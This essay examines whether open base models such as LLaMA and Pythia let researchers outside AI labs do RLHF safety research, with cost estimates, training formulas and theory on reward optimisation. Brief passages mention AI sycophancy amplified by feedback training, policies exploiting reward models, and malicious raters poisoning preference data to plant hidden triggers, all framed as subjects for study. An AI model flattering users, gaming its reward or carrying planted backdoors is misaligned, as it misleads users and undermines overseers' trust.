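# Open base models and whether they made RLHF safety research possible outside AI labs

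## Feedback training, base models and the claim about open releases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer the raters would pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. AI companies use this method to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for safety researchers to care about RLHF. It is a practical way to make deployed systems behave well, and it is also a basic technique for studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

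Feedback training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or please raters. Until 2023 a handful of companies held the strongest base models. In February of that year Meta released LLaMA to researchers, and in April the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators presented Pythia. A common claim is that such releases opened RLHF safety research to outside researchers, meaning universities, nonprofits, independent groups and small firms. The reasoning is that feedback training costs little once somebody else has paid for the base model.

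Policy documents repeat a general version of this claim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that open release lets groups with fewer resources replicate, study and build on existing systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research among the benefits. Those statements are about research in general and don't address the narrower, partly historical question of whether base models were what outside RLHF researchers had been missing.

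### What a base model does

In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

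In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) took 67% of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 15% from a separately cleaned version of the same archive. The rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. They trained the larger LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens of this mixture. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

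A base model continues a prompt the way a document in its training text might have continued. The result can look like an answer at first, but it often turns into something else. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) includes an example, in which a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters summarizes the same Reddit post before and after feedback training. In the post, from a forum about petty revenge, the writer's mother turned up the television at 8:30 in the morning, woke the writer and refused to turn it down. The writer blocked the bedroom door and played "Gangnam Style" on repeat with the bass at full until the mother shut off the internet. The prompt ends with "TL;DR:", the label that Reddit users put before a short summary.

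The base model wrote one accurate line about the loud television, then invented the header of a new post in the same forum and repeated one mildly self-insulting sentence until it reached the length limit. After training on example summaries, the model wrote one sentence about the television and one about the music, then stopped. After reinforcement learning, it also mentioned that the noise annoyed the mother, and ended with "Got some sweet revenge".

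The base model's first line was acceptable, but the model had no tendency to give one answer and stop, because pretraining does not train for that. Other base outputs in the same paper have similar problems. Given a post by a runner with sore knees, a smaller Pythia model wrote a passable summary and then a reply from an imaginary person with the same complaint.

### RLHF in three steps

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example answers. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They put a special end marker after every summary so the model also learned when to stop.

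The next step is to build the reward model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and a collection of such labelled pairs makes up the preference data (92,858 pairs in this case). The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. For each pair, training tries to lower this loss:

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

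Here x is the prompt, r(x, preferred) is the score for the answer the rater chose, and r(x, rejected) is the score for the other answer. The logarithm is natural. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice.

For the petty-revenge post, the reward model scored the base model's output at −8.18, the SFT summary at 0.97 and the summary after reinforcement learning at 3.96. If a rater prefers the reinforcement-learning summary to the SFT summary, the difference is 2.99, σ gives about 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. If the rater prefers the SFT summary, the loss is 3.04, and training pushes the two scores strongly in the opposite direction. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, the value for a coin toss. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no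 natural zero. Huang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries average zero.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. Another copy of the SFT model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the copy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The first RLHF work on language models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The score alone would be a poor target. A reward model is an approximation, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and with enough training against it the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. To limit it, the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

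r(x, y) − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x) )

In this formula y is the answer and r(x, y) its score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, here the frozen SFT model, gives to the same answer. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers that the model in training generates. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. Huang and colleagues chose 0.05, so a gain of three points in score, about the gap between the two trained summaries above, offsets a divergence of up to 60. Training raises the average of the whole expression over many prompts, in their case by generating a million summaries.

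"Feedback training" here covers RLHF and its variants, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

In this set-up, the SFT model is the base model with further training, and both the reward model and the model that reinforcement learning adjusts start from the SFT model. A poor base model can therefore harm all three, which is a large part of why people think open releases mattered so much. RLHF for language models normally starts from a pretrained base, although Casper and colleagues mark pretraining as an optional step 0. RLHF has also worked in simulated control tasks that involve no language model.

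### Why researchers want to run the training themselves

Anyone with an account can send queries to a commercial chatbot and observe its outputs, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box access. White-box access is full access to the system, including its internal activations and the ability to retrain it, and grey-box access lies somewhere between. Black-box access is often enough to find out that a model misbehaves, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the feedback training caused the misbehaviour, because the user cannot change the training.

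Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and they say the exact cause is unclear. One possible cause is the choice of raters, because OpenAI selected people who agreed with its own researchers' judgements. The obvious test is to train the same base model twice, with two groups of raters and everything else held fixed. Questioning the finished product cannot replace that experiment. Studying sabotage also requires training a model. A malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Casper and colleagues did not know how feasible this would be. A researcher can hardly test it by slipping poisoned labels into a company's rating operation, but can easily poison a private copy of the data.

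Researchers also need to compare a chatbot with the model from before the feedback training. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, already occurs in pretrained models, and RLHF amplifies it in some cases. Without the base model, researchers cannot tell how much of a chatbot's sycophancy came before the feedback training. Outsiders have sometimes not known which training a model had received. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, recall the news that only one model in OpenAI's instruction-following series, Davinci003, had gone through reinforcement learning with PPO. Some people then began to doubt that reinforcement learning mattered much, because Davinci003's predecessor already worked very well without PPO.

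Results from reinforcement learning can vary with the random numbers that start a run, so Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Experiments are easier to repeat on a downloaded model, which stays the same, than on a company's model, even when they involve only queries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that replication depends on stable access to a proprietary model after newer versions have replaced it, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that older models often become unavailable.

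None of this strictly requires a public download. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* lists the base model among the things outside reviewers need, and notes that a company could offer it through an API, a programming interface to a model on the company's own machines. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API. Whether such services could have replaced open releases depends on what they allow and who decides that.

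### Open-weight and fully open models

The word "open" covers several arrangements. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the weights) that people can download, run and retrain. Journalists and companies often call such models open source, but most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A fully open model comes with its data and code as well. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models a company keeps entirely to itself, through API access and API fine-tuning, to open weights and finally full openness without restrictions on use.

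Few model families are as open as Pythia. It consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in a known order. Biderman and colleagues published the training code and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. LLaMA's release was more limited. Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available sources and described the mixture, but they released the models to the research community without the assembled dataset.

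The weights of the base model are usually enough for an RLHF experiment, because the experiment begins where pretraining ended. The training data matter when a researcher wants to trace a behaviour back further, for example to find out whether a model picked up an opinion from web pages or from raters. Tse and colleagues make the related point that open weights let other people replicate work on a model but not reproduce its training from end to end. An open-weight release is also little help for RLHF experiments if it contains only the finished assistant and not the base model.

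### Three versions of the claim

"Open base models made outside RLHF safety research possible" can mean several things, and evidence for one reading may do nothing for another.

The necessity version of the claim is that no useful RLHF safety experiments happen without a capable open base model. Findings from small, weak models could refute it if they later held up on strong ones, and so could experiments that outsiders ran through a company's API. But much depends on how "useful" and "capable" are defined, and a defender who keeps narrowing the definitions can make this version true by definition.

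In the sufficiency version, once such a base model exists, the rest can be done cheaply. Someone can accept that the model was necessary and still reject this, for instance because they think outside groups also needed tens of thousands of human comparisons that they could not afford. The difference matters to funders because paying for one more open base model would lead to a lot of safety research if sufficiency holds, but if it doesn't, the same money might do more good spent on raters or engineers.

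The binding-constraint version says that base models were the main constraint on replication before 2023. Outsiders did have base models then. Touvron and colleagues name four open ones that came before LLaMA (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM), and the largest OPT and BLOOM models had 175 and 176 billion parameters. But they wrote that none could compete with Google's PaLM-62B or with Chinchilla, from its sister company DeepMind, neither of which the public could download. So the version worth testing is about base-model quality, meaning how well a model predicts text and how often it can already produce good outputs. Size is a poor guide to quality, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

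The rival explanations are that outside researchers lacked preference data, the know-how to make the training work, trustworthy ways to evaluate the results, or sufficient access to the companies' own models. Dubois and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both list what made feedback training hard to reproduce, and neither list includes the base model. This is weaker evidence than it might seem against the claim that base models were the binding constraint, because both groups wrote after the 2023 releases and already had open base models to build on (LLaMA for Dubois, Pythia for Huang).

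The question also matters to an older dispute over whether RLHF research helped safety at all or mainly made AI products more useful and hastened dangerous capabilities. One argument for the research is that building the method exposes real failures that people can study. Knowledge of those failures is less useful to people outside the labs if only the labs can check it. Casper and colleagues observed in 2023 that research and product teams knew of many such failures, but little public work had set them out systematically.

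## What feedback training costs next to pretraining

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives early compute figures for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The figures are in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations (FLOP). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9, and PPO took 60, so together they used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

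The PPO figure includes some pretraining text OpenAI mixed in because PPO alone made the model worse at several public benchmarks. The total leaves out the smaller, 6-billion-parameter reward model, any failed runs, and pay for the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers. Ouyang and colleagues still concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, at that point, a better use of money than training larger ones. Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the full-size GPT-3.

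Sixty petaflop/s-days is a small share of GPT-3's pretraining compute, but it is still about 40% of what it took to pretrain Pythia-6.9B, by the estimate below.

### A worked estimate

Published settings allow the same comparison for a model that outsiders could download. The figures here are estimates, worked out from those settings.

Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: roughly 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. For Pythia-6.9B and its 300 billion tokens, pretraining therefore took about

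6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

For PPO, take the run in which Huang and colleagues generated a million summaries. Each sequence has 565 tokens (512 for the Reddit post, including padding, and 53 for the summary), which makes 565 million tokens in all. PPO goes over every batch four times and updates two models: the policy, which writes the summaries, and a value model, which predicts from an unfinished summary how well it will score. The updates cost

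4 × 2 × 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.65 × 10^8) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Sampling and scoring add about five passes through a model, each using 2 FLOP per parameter per token. One pass generates the summary, and the other four compute its probability under the policy, its probability under the starting model, the reward model's score and the value model's predictions. Together they add 0.4 × 10^20 FLOP, bringing the total to about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.8% of pretraining. The close match with InstructGPT is partly luck, since the share depends on how many summaries the researchers generated and how much text the base model was trained on.

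Converting this to days requires knowing what fraction of a chip's theoretical speed the training achieves. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few pretraining steps for Pythia-6.9B and extrapolated that the full run would take 32 days on eight H100s, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres. This means the training would run at 57% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. At the same efficiency, the PPO run would take 14 hours.

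The PPO run would take longer in practice, because reinforcement learning keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that chips run at 5 to 20% of their maximum speed in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, which both ranges include, the PPO run takes 3.3 days, and its share of machine time is nearer 10% than 2%.

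Newer base models get far more pretraining. Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba gave for its Qwen2.5 series in 2024, takes about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than twice the figure for GPT-3 and would keep the same eight H100s busy for over five years. The PPO run takes the same compute as before, which is now 0.03% of pretraining.

Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, pretraining costs $9,000 to $18,000 for Pythia-6.9B and $560,000 to $1.1 million for the newer model, before counting staff, data or mistakes. The PPO run costs $1,000 to $2,000 for either model. Releasing the newer model therefore gives outside researchers about sixty times as much computing as EleutherAI gave them with Pythia-6.9B.

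### Memory and slow sampling

Despite its low FLOP count, PPO wasn't easy to run, because it needs a lot of memory. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient RLHF* that the standard method keeps at least four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, which the KL penalty needs. The policy and the value model are the two being trained, and they take up much more memory than their weights alone because training also stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every parameter.

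For LLaMA-7B, Santacroce and colleagues estimated that PPO on all the parameters would need about 220 GB of memory, even when handling one example at a time. The GPU they used, Nvidia's A100, has 80 GB. They did not run this version, citing its "extreme cost". Supervised fine-tuning needs less than a third as much memory, so a group could be able to fine-tune LLaMA on example answers but not to do the reinforcement learning.

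Sampling was the other difficulty. A model can train on all the tokens of a text at once, but it has to generate them one at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Using a memory-saving version of PPO that did fit on one A100, Santacroce and colleagues measured 18.75 seconds per example, of which generating and scoring the answer took 17.23 seconds and updating the models took 1.52. Sampling and scoring are only about a sixth of the work in the FLOP estimate above, so that estimate is a poor guide to how long training takes.

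In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) used 96 A100 GPUs on twelve machines to run PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model needed fewer, but they used a set-up meant for much larger models in order to find its problems. They compared PPO with three simpler methods that train on existing answers scored by a reward model. These methods ran on four machines and used about 9% of the computing that PPO did. The best of them puts the score into the prompt, so that users can ask for a high-scoring answer. Human raters found it about as helpful as PPO. The other two did worse than PPO, and one did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning.

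### Cheaper ways to train

Several techniques brought the requirements down. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and only B and A change during training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The gradients and running averages shrink by the same factor of 256. With LoRA, Santacroce and colleagues got PPO on LLaMA-7B down from the estimated 220 GB to 68 GB, which fits on a single A100.

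They then saved more memory by sharing models. The policy is the frozen starting model plus an adapter, so they could store one copy and switch the adapter off to get the starting model back. They also trained the reward model and the SFT model as one network, which left a single full model with two adapters. The memory for model weights fell from 53 GB to 16 GB. That left room for larger batches, and the time per example fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. For LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 judged the results better than with ordinary LoRA, but for a 1.3-billion-parameter model they were worse.

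Quantisation stores weights at lower precision. Seven billion parameters take 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Researchers can quantise the frozen weights and train LoRA adapters on top at higher precision.

Sharding also helps when there are several GPUs. By default, each GPU holds a full copy of the weights, gradients and running averages. Sharding splits them across the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the other parts when it needs them. Offloading moves data to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. For their 6.9-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues sharded gradients and running averages over eight H100s and offloaded the reward model and the frozen SFT model.

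DPO goes further and removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling. For one labelled pair of answers, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(preferred|x)/π₀(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π₀(rejected|x)] )

The symbols mean the same as before, and this is the reward model's loss with the separate model's score r(x, y) replaced by β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Lowering the loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. With a larger β, the same change in probability has more effect on the loss, so training tends to move the model less far from where it started.

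Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, with one pass over their 92,858 pairs. If each answer with its post fills 638 tokens, the length they padded their preference data to, this takes about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP for Pythia-6.9B. That is 1/35 of the compute for the PPO run and 0.05% of the compute for pretraining. The run would take about 25 minutes on eight H100s at pretraining efficiency.

DPO has drawbacks as a substitute. At all three model sizes that Huang and colleagues tested, DPO's implicit score picked the human-preferred summary less often than a separate reward model did. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, and several studies have found that this works less well than training on answers the model has just written. DPO's savings don't help with some safety questions. To study how a policy exploits a separate reward model, for example, a researcher has to train one and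 run reinforcement learning against it.

Online DPO is a compromise in which the model generates two fresh answers, a reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed it against PPO in *Asynchronous RLHF*, using eight H100s, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and 100,000 training examples. PPO took 507 minutes (68 GPU-hours). Online DPO took 213 minutes (28 GPU-hours), or 154 minutes (21 GPU-hours) when some GPUs generated new answers while others trained on slightly older ones. GPT-4o preferred the online DPO model's answers to human-written ones 57% of the time, compared with 53% for PPO and 32% for the SFT model that both started from.

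Much of the improvement since 2023 was in software. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote short answers twelve times faster with a library built for generating text than with the most popular training library, and the gap grew with model size.

At the rental prices above, their PPO run costs $100 to $200. Training on ten times as many examples at the same speed would take three and a half days, close to the estimate for the Pythia run, although the answers were longer and other settings differed. These figures support the premise that preference training is cheap next to pretraining for models of this size.

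### The cost of a whole project

Research takes more than one run. Huang and colleagues did four PPO runs at 6.9 billion parameters, one for each random seed, which together took about 7% of the compute used to pretrain the base model. Feng and Pilanci (2026) did over 216 training runs for *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. They froze Llama-3.1-8B and trained only a small network on top of it, so the runs were small enough for one consumer graphics card. A project with 216 runs, each the size of one of those PPO runs, would take almost four times the compute used to pretrain Pythia-6.9B, but still under 7% of the compute used to pretrain the model with 18 trillion tokens.

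A research budget can far exceed the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three AI companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the training runs behind their released models. Those runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. An academic project would cost four to ten times as much as the run it reports if the same proportions applied, but they may well not, because these companies also pay for pretraining experiments, while an outside group can follow a published recipe and skip much of the trial and error.

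Whether a group can do this training depends on the hardware it already has. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use them for weeks. Only 10% had any access to H100s. Renting more was rarely possible because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some described waiting two or three days for a turn on shared machines. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic chat groups, so it may not be representative, but evidence from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation was similar. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that people who develop new methods often prototype on about one 48 GB GPU each and then share a handful of machines with eight A100s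 each.

On hardware like this, the difference between the two kinds of training is large. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that pretraining Pythia-6.9B would take 170 days on four A100s and 77 days on eight, well beyond what most respondents could reserve. PPO with LoRA on a model of that size fits on one A100. Between 70 and 80% of respondents already used their GPUs for things like fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, while 17% did any pretraining, all of it on models with under a billion parameters. (The smallest Pythia models are within reach. The one with 410 million parameters takes 12 days on four A100s.)

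*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021 and found no evidence that those in industry had significantly more compute than those in universities. This complicates the idea that academics were simply short of hardware, but "industry" here covers a wide range of employers, and an average over them hides the few companies that could train something like GPT-3. In the same survey, about 88% of participants had access to less than a tenth of all the GPUs.

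### Large-scale reinforcement learning

The runs described so far all train a model to give answers that raters, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. Since 2024, AI companies have used much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning and agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. The reward often comes from checking the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program works. The model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any reward, and training continues as long as the results keep improving.

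Feedback training can be done on a small scale. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in 129 minutes on four mid-range GPUs, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 53%. More ambitious runs need much more compute, even with small models. *MOLT* (2026) reports 68.55 hours on 16 GPUs for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 164.77 hours when generation and training had to alternate. In *LlamaRL* (2025), reinforcement learning used 256 GPUs for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and 1,024 GPUs for one with 405 billion.

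*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the largest single run, to study how results improve as reinforcement learning gets longer. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model of that size with PPO in 68 GPU-hours.

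| Training | Source | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, 8B chat model, generation and training overlapping | Noukhovitch and colleagues | 21 |
| PPO, 8B chat model | Noukhovitch and colleagues | 68 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, 1.5B model | *MOLT* | 1,100 |
| Pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, extrapolated | Khandelwal and colleagues | 6,100 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, 8B model, one comparison run | Khatri and colleagues | 3,500 to 16,000 |
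| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, 8B model, longest run | Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 |

The GPUs differ in type, and Khatri and colleagues had the newest, so the gap is, if anything, larger than the table shows. Their longest run would take well over a year on eight GPUs.

They fit the results of each training method with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. This helps groups with little hardware, because they can estimate the result of a full run from part of one.

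There are limits to how small that part can be. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about eight days on eight GPUs, because the fit was unstable there. They also found that some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with more. An outside group could therefore pick the wrong method or miss a failure that only appears late in training. Khatri and colleagues write that the dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

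Some of these runs still look small as a share of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That is only about twice InstructGPT's share, but it amounts to 100,000 GPU-hours, or $150,000 to $300,000 at the rental prices above. An outside group has to pay the full amount, which can be high even at a low percentage when the base model is very large.

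The percentage has also been rising. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in 2026, is a more extreme case. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot used for pretraining.

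The 85% includes further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the previous version was trained, first with further pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor does not say how the compute divides between the two stages. Even so, the open base model accounted for a small part of the total compute, whereas InstructGPT's base model accounted for most of it.

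Cursor's case partly supports the claim about open releases, since a company without its own base model could build a strong coding agent from a free one. But it is poor evidence that a university group could do the same. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights alone take up more than 2,000 GB, and a machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. Quantised to 4 bits, the weights would take up about 520 GB, which would fit but leave little room for training.

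## Why the result depends on what the base model can already do

The low cost of feedback training only helps outside researchers if the training works on the base models they can download. There is reason to expect trouble with weak ones, because the exact solution to the objective that RLHF maximises is a reweighted copy of the starting model.

### The best outcome training can reach

The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model with the highest possible value gives each answer the probability

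π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. For any model π, the objective rearranges to

−β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π*(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best π is π*, which makes the divergence zero.

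Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward would have been. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so habits that don't affect the reward carry over from the starting model.

Suppose every good answer scores one point more than every bad one, and β is 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a good answer (its probability divided by the probability of a bad one) by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. If the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time, the trained model gives one about 60% of the time. If the starting model gives a good answer one time in a million, the trained model gives one about 148 times in a million.

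In theory, a smaller β removes this limit. Huang and colleagues chose a β of 0.05, at which a three-point gap in score multiplies the odds by about 10^26. But with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and Korbak and colleagues list several tasks in which such collapse produced repetitive, less fluent text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a very small β can also push a model towards ever fewer valid answers.

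Real runs also stop before they reach the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early at a chosen KL divergence. The formula is therefore a better guide to what training favours than to what finished models are like.

### Training has to find good answers first

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples, so it can't reinforce a good answer that never appears. If the model gives a good answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, with 64 tries per prompt, that chance is about 47% if p is 1%, but only about 0.6% if p is 0.01%.

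| Good answers from the starting model | Good answers at the optimum (gap of 1, β = 0.2) | Chance of at least one good answer in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 0.006% |

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what happens when every try fails. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage,

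Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If one answer out of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight earn 0, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient. The same happens when all eight succeed.

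A reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare in RLHF and there is usually some gradient to follow. This helps if scores rise gradually from bad answers to good ones. Otherwise, training only makes the highest-scoring bad answers more likely.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) bound the number of samples this search needs. They measure coverage as the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts and answers, which is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a high-reward one appears by chance. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that doesn't query the reward for a sizeable share of all possible answers must draw a number of samples that grows with the smaller of this ratio and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

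This is why lowering β can increase the number of samples needed. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives an answer 99.8% of the time that the base model gives only once in a million samples. The coverage ratio is then about a million, so finding that answer by sampling from the base model takes about a million samples on average.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a modest number of reward labels, even when poor coverage means it must sample many responses. Ordinary online DPO can need more labels as well as more samples. Their proofs cover a simplified model, equivalent to freezing every layer of the network except the last, so they show how these requirements grow but can't predict them for a particular run.

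Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar result for another simplified setting, in which each prompt has one correct answer. The number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model gives the correct answer. For prompts on which the base model does little better than chance, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking each step instead of only the final result avoids this exponential growth. For example, if an answer has twenty steps with ten options each, a blind guess is correct once in 10^20 tries, but checking each step reduces the search to about 200 checks, ignoring other factors.

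### The reward model and the behaviour under study

The starting model in all these formulas is the SFT model, and supervised fine-tuning can make up for some of a base model's defects. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a model to stop after one summary, but they are unlikely to teach it much medicine.

A weak base model also tends to produce a weak reward model, and the formula depends on the gap between the scores the reward model gives to good and bad answers. If that gap is 0.5 instead of 1, the multiplier falls from 148 to 12, and a model that starts at 1% good answers ends at 11% instead of 60%. With no gap, training doesn't change the share of good answers. A reward model that cannot check a calculation may even score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, and training then makes wrong answers more common.

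Some of a reward model's errors come from the human raters it imitates, and a better base model cannot fix those. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other on only 68% of comparisons in one early RLHF project and 72% in another.

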